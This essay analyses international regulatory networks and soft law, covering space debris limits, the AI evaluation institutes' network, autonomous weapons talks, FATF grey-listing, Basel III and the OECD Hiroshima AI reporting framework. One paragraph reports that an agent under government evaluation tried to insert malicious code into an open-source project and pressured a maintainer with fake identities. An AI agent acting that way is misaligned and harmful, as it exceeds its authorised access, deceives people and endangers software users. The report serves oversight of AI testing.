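Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described transgovernmental contact of this kind in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974) and stressed that cabinets and heads of government do not closely control it. Officials in regular contact adjust their policies to one another and may come to see each other as professional colleagues. An agency can ally with a similar agency abroad against other parts of its own government. For example, an environment ministry might encourage its counterpart abroad to press for a pollution rule that the industry ministry at home opposes.

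Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) treated networks of government officials as a large part of how states now govern. The officials first exchange data about a shared problem. They then compare methods, and those with weaker methods often copy the others. Eventually they write common guidance, which each member applies at home under powers it already has. Kal Raustiala had pointed out in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) that the copying is mostly one-way, with other regulators adopting the methods of those in large markets such as the United States and the European Union.

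A network's guidance has only as much legal force as its members can give it. A licensing authority can refuse a licence to a company that ignores the guidance, but a research institute can only publish it.

### Verdier's objection

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that networks of regulators coordinate well but fail where states' interests conflict. Regulators answer to politicians and industries at home, so they are unlikely to accept a rule that hurts domestic companies for the benefit of foreigners. They also have little to trade, because a securities regulator can offer concessions only on securities, while a government negotiating a trade treaty can give way on steel to gain on farm exports. If a member agrees to a rule but doesn't apply it, the others have few ways to make it do so. Verdier drew these conclusions from networks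 of bank, securities and competition regulators.

Defenders of networks argue that repeated contact may change what officials want and gives them a reputation among their peers to protect. Chris Brummer, in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (2012), argued that markets and international lenders also put pressure on countries that ignore financial standards. Defenders add that treaties also have trouble with conflicting interests, since a state that expects to lose can refuse to ratify.

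The point about treaties is right, but it only shows that the problem is hard for everyone. The claim that contact changes officials' minds is difficult to test, because officials who agree after ten years of meetings may have wanted much the same thing at the start. Verdier's objection is most useful as a prediction that networks will produce a lot of detailed guidance on methods, where every member gains from doing the same thing, and much less on who should bear a burden.

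### The 25-year limit for satellites

Space debris is a good test of this prediction, because removing a satellite shortens one operator's mission but benefits all operators. A dead satellite 800 kilometres up can stay in orbit for more than a century, and a collision can break it into thousands of fragments. To prevent this, an operator can save some of the fuel that would have kept the satellite working longer and use it at the end of the mission to lower the orbit until the thin upper atmosphere drags the satellite down.

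In 1993, NASA and the European, Russian and Japanese space agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, where their engineers compared data and computer models of how debris builds up. In 1995, NASA adopted a safety standard that limited how long its spacecraft could stay in low Earth orbit to 25 years after the end of a mission. The limit was a compromise between the risk of collisions and the cost of fuel. The committee added it to its own guidelines in 2002.

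| Year | Document | Limit for leaving low orbit | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NASA safety standard | 25 years | NASA's own programmes |
| 2002 | Debris committee's guidelines | 25 years | Nobody |
| 2007 | UN guidelines | No number | Nobody |
| 2010 | ISO 24113, on debris mitigation | 25 years | Companies whose contract or licence requires it |
| 2011 | French technical rules for space operations | 25 years | Operators that need a French licence |
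| 2022 | US Federal Communications Commission rule | 5 years | Operators that need the commission's approval |

The UN version, which more than 60 countries had to agree on, omits the number. It recommends only that operators limit how long their objects stay in low orbit, though it refers readers to the committee's guidelines for more detail. The document with the widest political support was therefore the least precise. Engineers and licensing authorities continued to use the number, and individual governments made it binding through powers they already had.

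Operators still often ignored the limit. NASA's inspector general reported in 2021 that worldwide compliance had averaged 20% to 30%, compared with the roughly 90% needed to slow the growth of debris. Some of the satellites counted were designed before the limit existed, but compliance was still about as low as Verdier would predict when one party bears the expense of a rule that benefits everyone. The committee's main achievement was to give regulators a limit they could copy.

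The five-year rule came from the Federal Communications Commission, not the committee. The commission is not a space agency, but it licenses satellites because they use radio. Its rule covers satellites launched after 29 September 2024, including those of foreign companies that want to serve American customers. One regulator of a large market could therefore cut the limit from 25 years to five without asking anyone abroad. The European Space Agency set the same limit for its own missions in 2023. NASA's earlier modelling had suggested that a shorter limit would help less than getting more operators to meet the old one, so the gain depends on how strictly regulators enforce the new limit.

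### How the AI institutes formed a network

Governments began to build a similar network for advanced AI in 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to a British taskforce of April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At the Seoul summit in May, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety.

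The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join separately from the EU. China is not a member.

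The members started by running the same tests and comparing their results. In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, including how each team ran the model, could change the scores. This matters for policy because governments that get different scores for the same model need to know whether they disagree about the model or just set up the test differently.

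A second exercise, in February 2025, covered safety in ten languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers did not always agree with the AI models that graded the answers. The third, that summer, tested agents, which the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) defines as AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. One part tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, in English and eight other languages. The other tested their cyber abilities and examined how much faults in the test machines and the wording of prompts affected the results.

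The third exercise was meant mainly to improve testing methods, so its results are little help in judging which models are safest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on the exercise, lists participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States, which has more leading AI companies than the other nine combined.

### A new name

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. National politics probably contributed too. The British institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025,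 and in June the Trump administration had turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The network's new name describes work that all its members can support. Measurement is useful both to governments that worry about losing control of AI and to those that want their companies to sell more of it. Members of such networks usually advocate for their own countries' interests, but they seldom say so in a press release. The American centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), undertakes to advocate for American interests in the network in NIST's February 2026 press release, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

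### The best practice document of July 2026

The network, NAAIMES, published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have a computer program or another AI model grade the answers. It draws most heavily on a NIST draft. This fits Raustiala's point about who copies whom.

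Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level biology questions, and has a published set of 200. Under the guidance, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator writes down the purpose of the test and exactly which ability it should measure.
2. The evaluator checks that the questions fit this purpose, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
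3. The evaluator splits the questions into separate sets, for example 5 for first experiments, 145 for improving the prompts and settings, and 50 for the final score.
4. The evaluator looks for the prompts and settings that bring out the model's real ability, without looking at the last 50 questions, and records every change.
5. After a small trial run, the evaluator runs the final test. If another AI model grades the answers, people check a sample of its grades.
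6. The evaluator keeps full logs, reports the uncertainty and reads transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

The separate final set is there because a score on questions the evaluator has already used to tune the prompts will usually be too high. But it makes the result less precise. If the model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of the score is

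$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 50 questions, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%. Another model that scored 70% might be just as good. Using all 200 questions would make the interval half as wide but the score less trustworthy. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and advises evaluators to calculate how many questions they need, a calculation that will show many published sets to be too small.

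This advice is sound, and a careful laboratory would already follow most of it. Its value is that it makes results from different countries comparable. But it does not bind the members or the companies whose models they test. It is written as what evaluators "should" do, and the institutes have not promised to follow it.

The guidance is also narrow in scope. After almost two years, the members had agreed on how to run tests that a computer can mark. The guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. These areas matter most for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested that members seek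 consensus on companies' safety frameworks, which would have meant taking a position on what companies ought to do.

Verdier's theory predicts this pattern, but there is a more innocent explanation. The guidance explains the choice on the grounds that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and it allows for later documents on other subjects. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, reports that agents will get particular attention next. Three members have meanwhile published their own papers, Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to do first when money is short. If the network agrees on how to test agents but never on which results should delay a release, Verdier's explanation will seem more plausible.

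The need for guidance on agents became obvious that same month, July 2026, when agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute found and disclosed the problem itself, and set out to change its methods.

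### Members with different powers

Most of the AI institutes cannot turn shared guidance into binding requirements. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, whereas the EU's AI Office both tests models and regulates the European market.

| Member or country | Role | Funding known in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Tests models and does research, but cannot make a company delay a release | £100 million until 2030 |
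| United States | Tests models and develops standards, since 2025 with more weight on national security and competitiveness | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Japan | Tests models and develops standards | Unclear |
| European Union | Enforces the AI Act and tests models | €46.5 million to set up |
| Canada | Tests models | C$50 million |
| Singapore | Does research, in an existing body that took on AI safety | $37 million to set up, in 2022 |
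| France | Tests models and supports innovation | Unclear |
| Germany | Will analyse models, under a mandate still unsettled in September 2026 | No institute yet |

The network's guidance could gain legal weight soonest in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for signatories' most important model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the guidance notes in a footnote. An evaluator who follows the guidance will have much of the evidence a company needs to show the AI Office. The code came out a year before the guidance and gives it no special status, so the AI Office would have to decide how much weight to give it.

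Elsewhere the institutes depend on companies for access to models. Wählisch argues that this makes it risky for an institute to criticise a company too strongly. A company can also mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was good enough. METR faces a similar problem as a private evaluator, but a government, unlike METR, can legislate to fix it.

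Germany now has to make these choices. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute to study the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. A public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack German banks brought the idea wider attention. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute.

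The institute's mandate matters more than its location. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a narrow research body that studies threats from the most capable models and does not regulate. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would also have it cover privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in hiring, health care and policing. Neither proposal settles who must act when the institute finds a serious danger. Germany already has a cybersecurity office and a network regulator that could order a company to fix a problem if the law allowed it, and the European AI Office has powers of its own. Wählisch warns that the institute's findings may change nothing without a fixed route for passing them from the testers to one of these bodies.

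### Rules that nobody writes down

Militaries can set a standard by operating similar equipment in similar ways for a long time, even if they never meet to write one. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss made this argument about weapons in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). Most research on international norms studies what diplomats and campaigners argue about in public. Bode and Huelss think that people who design, test and use weapons also create norms, because their routines establish which ways of doing so count as normal and acceptable.

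Air defence shows how this might work. A missile can reach a ship within seconds of appearing on radar, too soon for a person to aim a gun. Since about 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles once a sailor has switched it to automatic. Other navies bought it or similar systems. Crews went from choosing each target to supervising the machine and stopping it if something looked wrong. Manuals and training then presented this as ordinary human control, and allied forces that exercised together learned the same routine.

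In *Meaning-less human control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems. They concluded that operators often had too little time, information or understanding to make a real decision, even though a person was formally in charge. In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile. The soldiers had very little time to question this and had been trained to trust the system.

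According to Bode and Huelss, this low level of control becomes the baseline for newer weapons. Diplomats are trying to define acceptable human control after decades of practice have already set a standard for it. Many governments also say that a new treaty should not restrict existing defensive systems. So the longer the talks last, the more existing practice a treaty will have to accommodate.

### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

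The talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for negotiating an agreement, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November that year.

Support for a treaty looked strong beforehand. In October, seven countries from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The protocol would be a binding addition to the convention. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject. By the middle of the conference, the campaign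 group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by a group that advocates a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", and then just an instrument. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" the instrument and include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to these words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

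The convention's group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". This drafting mandate is somewhat better than another two years of open discussion, since the experts have to produce a text, but either Russia or the United States can still stop that text from becoming a protocol.

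This outcome gives practice more time to develop, as Bode and Huelss would expect. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike targets on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely. But the failure of the talks does not show that practice has set a norm, because Russia and the United States have strategic reasons to avoid restrictions and would probably have opposed a treaty even if the Phalanx had never existed.

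A more basic objection is that a habit becomes a norm only if people think it is right, and soldiers may accept a fast automatic gun because they see no alternative. Similarly, a practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it and believe that the law requires or permits it. That shared belief is hard to claim when 98 states are on the campaigners' list. It is also unclear why people who accept a machine that shoots at missiles should accept one that targets people. And because militaries keep many of their procedures secret, outsiders can't easily identify the common practice or disprove the theory.

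Some of the practice is also written down. Since 2012, a US Defense Department directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Bode and Huelss could answer that somebody still has to decide what is appropriate, and that officers will base that decision on how they already work. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by checking whether officials cite existing systems when approving new ones.

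The history of landmines is the best evidence on whether a treaty can overturn an established practice. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades when parties to the weapons convention adopted only partial limits on them in 1996. Canada and other governments then left the consensus process and negotiated a complete ban, which 122 states signed in December 1997. Most countries gave up a weapon that their soldiers had thought normal. But Russia, China and the United States never joined, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to withdraw. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also leave the Geneva talks and negotiate separately, but they would have to do it without the countries developing most of the weapons.

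## How non-binding rules are enforced

Verdier argued that members of a network have few ways to make one another follow its rules. Outsiders often have more, and they don't need a treaty or a court to use them: a bank can close a foreign client's account, a lender can attach a condition to a loan, and a customer can buy from someone else. If enough of them require compliance with a voluntary rule, breaking it becomes expensive.

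### From bad grades to lost business

Peer review is the mildest enforcement tool. Officials from other countries compare a member's laws with the agreed standard and publish what they find. The Basel Committee does this for bank rules, with a separate report on each member. In December 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The EU kept the lower requirement. A bad grade embarrasses officials, but it has few other consequences if nobody outside the network acts on it.

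Public listing makes a grade easier to act on. A bank's compliance department can check in seconds whether Iraq is on a list, but few bankers will read a long evaluation of the country's financial laws.

Members can also refuse to trade with a country that breaks the rules. Countries in the Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, trade rough diamonds only with each other. In 2004 they expelled the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it in 2007.

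Certification works in a similar way when buyers reject anything uncertified. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority. A group of these authorities and browser makers writes the rules for issuing certificates. In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority that had repeatedly broken the rules and been slow to fix its mistakes. Mozilla and Apple followed. In early 2025, Entrust sold its website certificate business to a competitor.

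Lenders and buyers can write a voluntary standard into a contract. Pakistan's 2019 loan programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, included steps against money laundering that an informal body had already asked the country to take. This works only on those who need the money, and rich countries seldom borrow from the IMF.

Adopting a non-binding rule into national law is the strongest way to enforce it, because a regulator can then fine a company or withdraw its licence. But it also gives each government a chance to weaken or postpone the rule.

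### How a country gets on the grey list and off it

The best-known public lists are those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Most countries outside the FATF belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same recommendations. The founders at first rejected blacklists and relied on peer review. The FATF published its first list in 2000 and moved to the present system in 2010.

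Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, describe the evaluation in detail. With the usual steps before and after listing, the process runs roughly like this:

1. At least six months before a visit, FATF staff agree a timetable with the country. A team of about five experts in law, finance and policing studies its laws and records.
2. The team spends about ten working days in the country, checking whether officials actually use those laws.
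3. Over at least 27 weeks, the team drafts a report and discusses it with the government and outside reviewers.
4. The plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, settles the final text and grades.
5. A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, its government agrees to an action plan and the plenary puts it on the grey list, which comes out every February, June and October.
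6. The country reports on its progress. Once it seems to have finished the plan, evaluators visit again to check, and the plenary votes to remove it.

A country on the FATF's grey list "has committed to resolve swiftly" its deficiencies (FATF, 2026). The black list is for countries with serious failings that have not cooperated enough. The FATF asks governments to make their banks check dealings with black-listed countries more carefully and, in the worst cases, to restrict those dealings. It has called for such countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

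South Africa went through nearly every stage. Evaluators visited in late 2019 and published a critical report in October 2021. Parliament amended several laws in December 2022, but the FATF still grey-listed the country in February 2023, with 22 actions to complete. The FATF removed South Africa from the list in October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria.

National regulators pass these decisions on to companies. In *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs told businesses that Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq had joined the grey list in June and that Algeria and Namibia had left it.

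### What grey-listing costs a country

Grey-listing does not formally restrict any transaction, so its cost to a listed country depends on how banks and investors respond. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) argued that banks and investors move money away from listed countries, which gives governments a reason to comply. This process, which she called market enforcement, requires that investors trust the assessor and that countries compete for capital. Morse found that listing increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. She also estimated, using quarterly banking data from 2010 to 2015, that listing reduced banks' cross-border liabilities by about 14%.

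The IMF's estimate is larger. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when countries were gray-listed. They used machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for, so the result depended less on their own choices. The estimate seems too high for a typical case, because many developing countries attract less foreign capital than that in an ordinary year.

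Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed, and found a smaller effect. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, inflows would be $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion lower if the fall lasted a year, compared with $7.6 billion lower on the IMF estimate. Outflows changed less consistently. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

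They also looked for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision, since banks may start to withdraw during the evaluation. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points then. This is better evidence that the list itself matters, but quarterly data provide few observations close to the date, and something else in the same quarter may have caused the drop. The data also miss money that moved to informal channels or cryptocurrency.

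A 2024 reanalysis of Morse's banking data, which Lagarda and Verastegui cite, found no reliable effect. Morse's model used economic statistics that were missing for most countries, so it covered only 656 of 3,288 observations and 10 of 47 listed countries. Without those statistics, the reanalysis could use 2,680 observations, and the estimated fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. There was also no clear effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

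A newer method with data up to 2020 gave a fall of roughly 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to a 26% rise. That range includes Morse's estimate, so this test can't show that listing is harmless. The simpler regression is stronger evidence against her result, although it left out economic conditions that might matter.

Banks have sources of information other than the FATF's lists, which may explain a weak effect of those lists. One compliance officer described 35 pages of lists, twelve to a page. Many banks also pay specialist companies for information on individual clients, which is more useful than a warning about a whole country. Thirteen large global banks wrote a standard questionnaire for checking other banks, and none of its 107 questions mentions the FATF's lists.

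Together, the studies suggest that grey-listing often reduces inflows somewhat, but probably by much less than 7.6% of GDP. Governments still try very hard to avoid it. The political scientist Jason Sharman quotes an official who compared the prospect of blacklisting to "a gun to the head". Governments may therefore respond more to the losses they expect than to those they would actually suffer. If so, the list can put pressure on them without doing much economic damage, but the threat could weaken if they notice that listed countries do fairly well.

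Changing a law is also easier than applying it. Panama left the grey list in February 2016 but returned in June 2019, after evaluators examined how well its system worked in practice, according to *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* by RUSI, a British security think tank. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 puts more weight on how well systems work in practice. None of the financial studies shows that listing reduces money laundering. Listing can also cause charities to lose access to finance when governments, banks and donors overreact, as Just Security reports in an article on "grey list induced panic".

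### What investors made of Basel III

Researchers can also use share prices to test whether a network's promises matter. The Basel Committee's Basel III agreement sets how much capital banks need to absorb losses, and the committee's members negotiated its main minimum requirements in 2009 and 2010. If investors had expected governments to ignore the agreement, news about it should not have affected bank share prices.

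An event study compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return one would normally expect. In its simplest form, the difference for bank $i$ on day $t$ is

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

where $R_{it}$ is the bank's return and $R_{mt}$ is the market's. The researcher estimates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from ordinary days. Suppose $\alpha_i$ is zero and a bank usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of the news and the bank falls 0.3%, the abnormal return is −1.5%.

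Wilf (2016), in *Credibility and Distributional Effects of International Banking Regulations*, examined how American bank shares reacted to five pieces of news about Basel III. The reactions were mixed, but the first reaction and the net effect of all five were negative. Foreign banks subject to the agreement lost about as much. Investors evidently expected the agreement to cost American banks money, which counts against the suspicion that American officials had designed it to favour those banks.

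Five events is a small sample, and bank shares had many other reasons to move in those years, including Congress's work on its own financial reform. Wilf concludes that such agreements affect companies "independent of domestic implementation". Prices did react before national rules existed, but a capital rule that no regulator applies costs a bank nothing, so investors presumably expected American regulators to apply this one. They were right about the 2010 minimums, which the regulators adopted in July 2013.

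Members have been much slower to apply the final part of Basel III, which the committee published in December 2017 and January 2019. They had agreed to apply it from 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee (2025) reported how many of its 27 members had applied it by the end of September 2025.

| Standard | Share of members where it was in force |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk, and the limit on how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement | About 80% |
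| Risk that the other party to a derivatives contract becomes less creditworthy | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk, revised | Nearly 40% |

In more than 40% of members, the final standards took effect only in the last 12 months of that period, at least 21 months late. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) says that by March about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly. This share is lower than the previous autumn's 80%, probably because it refers to the whole package.

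The United States has been among the slowest to adopt the Basel rules. American regulators withdrew a controversial 2023 proposal and issued new ones in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). The EU postponed its market risk rules and Britain postponed most of its package until January 2027, both partly because they were uncertain about American plans.

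The committee publishes a colour-coded record of which members are late, based on information they supply, but it can do little else. Outsiders have little reason to help. A bank that deals with a grey-listed country may face extra checks and legal risk, whereas a bank's shareholders may earn more if its government delays a capital rule. Wilf's result supports this, because investors who marked down bank shares on news of the agreement were unlikely to punish a government for applying it late.

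### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. At the G7's request, the OECD set up a reporting framework to monitor how organisations apply it, and launched this in February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers online. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects:

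- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- ways to show where content came from
- research on AI safety
- work that benefits people and the wider world

Companies mostly answer the questionnaire in their own words, so two companies can describe very different safety tests under the same heading. The second version, from May 2026, has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI. It also covers agents and is easier for small businesses to complete.

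By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, assuming two unnamed American entries are both Google's, which seems likely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea had each reported twice. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had not reported.

The OECD encourages organisations to update their reports every year, but 9 of the first 25, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again. In May, the OECD (2026) named both companies among 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Six months later, only 20 of the 55 had a 2026 report on the list. The French developer Mistral AI had also pledged, but had no report on the list. Some reports may still have been on their way, since organisations can submit them at any time.

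Nobody checks the answers on the public's behalf. The OECD warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. Its staff analyse the reports in aggregate, which can show what many companies claim to do. Journalists or competitors could also compare an answer with a company's other statements, and a false answer might make the company liable under ordinary consumer or securities law.

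An organisation that does not take part faces no penalty. It misses a place on the OECD's website and perhaps some internal benefits, which participants described in *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Non-participants might one day also be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts. In May 2025, Japan approved a guideline on how its ministries should buy and use generative AI. Its drafters consulted the results of the Hiroshima process, according to the OECD, but this falls far short of refusing to buy from companies that haven't reported.

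The Hiroshima framework so far publishes companies' descriptions of their own work without independent peer review. The FATF, by contrast, sends evaluators to each country to judge how well it meets the FATF's standards. Simplifying the questionnaire will probably bring in more small organisations, but it gives Meta or xAI no new reason to report.

### When enforcement without law works

A government or company that considers only its own costs will follow a voluntary rule if

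$$C < d \times g \times L$$

where $C$ is the cost of following the rule, $d$ is the chance that others notice a breach, $g$ is the share of some needed service that its suppliers would then withhold, and $L$ is the loss from having none of that service. What counts is how large the rule-breaker believes these quantities to be, as the FATF's lists suggest.

Suppose following a rule costs $20 million and losing the service would cost $100 million. If others would notice half of all breaches and suppliers with 80% of the market would refuse to deal with an offender, the expected loss from breaking the rule is $40 million, so complying is cheaper. If only suppliers with 30% of the market would refuse, the expected loss falls to $15 million and breaking the rule is cheaper.

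Enforcement without law works best when everyone needs the service, outsiders can observe the conduct, and a few gatekeepers control access and are willing to act. Web certificates meet all these conditions. A certificate authority has no business if browsers reject its certificates. Public logs reveal many of its mistakes. A handful of companies make nearly all the browsers, and they want their users to be safe.

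Developers of the most capable AI models depend on a few suppliers for computing power. They need very large numbers of advanced chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. Many also rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The United States used this dependence in October 2022 when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but those restrictions were legally binding.

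The suppliers have not made a safety framework a general condition of sale, and they have financial reasons not to. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested in several of its customers. These suppliers may earn more if the developers grow quickly, just as a bank's shareholders may earn more when its capital requirement is low. A supplier that imposed the condition alone would also risk losing customers to its rivals.

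Business customers could also apply pressure, but there are far more of them and they would find it harder to act together. If a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, neither the developer nor its suppliers can take them back.

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework or filed a Hiroshima report, and they can test a released model. Only evaluators inside a company can see much of what happens before release, and few companies have let them in. Without such evaluators, a chip supplier that wanted to refuse to supply unsafe developers would have to rely largely on the developers' own accounts of their safety.

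## What makes a network formalise, and how far

The Basel Committee and the IMF both faced heavy criticism after the financial crisis of 2008, but the crisis changed the committee much more. By early 2013 the committee had doubled its number of member jurisdictions and adopted its first charter. The IMF had much more money to lend, but its constitution was nearly the same. *Explaining institutional change in global financial regulation* (Linder and Rixen, 2025) compared 16 global financial regulators from 1967 to 2017 and found a similar contrast.

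### Why a crisis changes loose bodies most

Linder and Rixen built a numerical indicator of institutionalisation, roughly how far a body runs on fixed rules and structures instead of its members' habits. They also sorted the regulators they studied into informal, contract-based and treaty-based institutions. In an earlier version, *Explaining Institutional Development in Global Financial Regulation Over Time*, they arrived at these types by modelling institutions as networks.

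They argue that a shock creates pressure for change, and that a body's existing design determines how much of this pressure has an effect. A simplified version of the argument is

$$\Delta Z = S\,(a - bZ)$$

where $Z$ is how institutionalised the body already is, on a scale from 0 to 1, $S$ is the size of the shock, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Suppose that $S$ is 1 and that $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4. A loose body that starts at 0.2 then rises by 0.32, while a treaty body that starts at 0.9 rises by only 0.04.

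The Basel Committee started near the bottom of such a scale. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974, a few months after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks with losses. It had no treaty and, for almost four decades, no charter. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel supplied its secretariat. Members liked to work unobserved. Zaring's *The Globalized Governance of Finance* quotes Huib Muller, who once chaired the committee, as saying, "We don't like publicity. We prefer, I might say, our hidden secret world".

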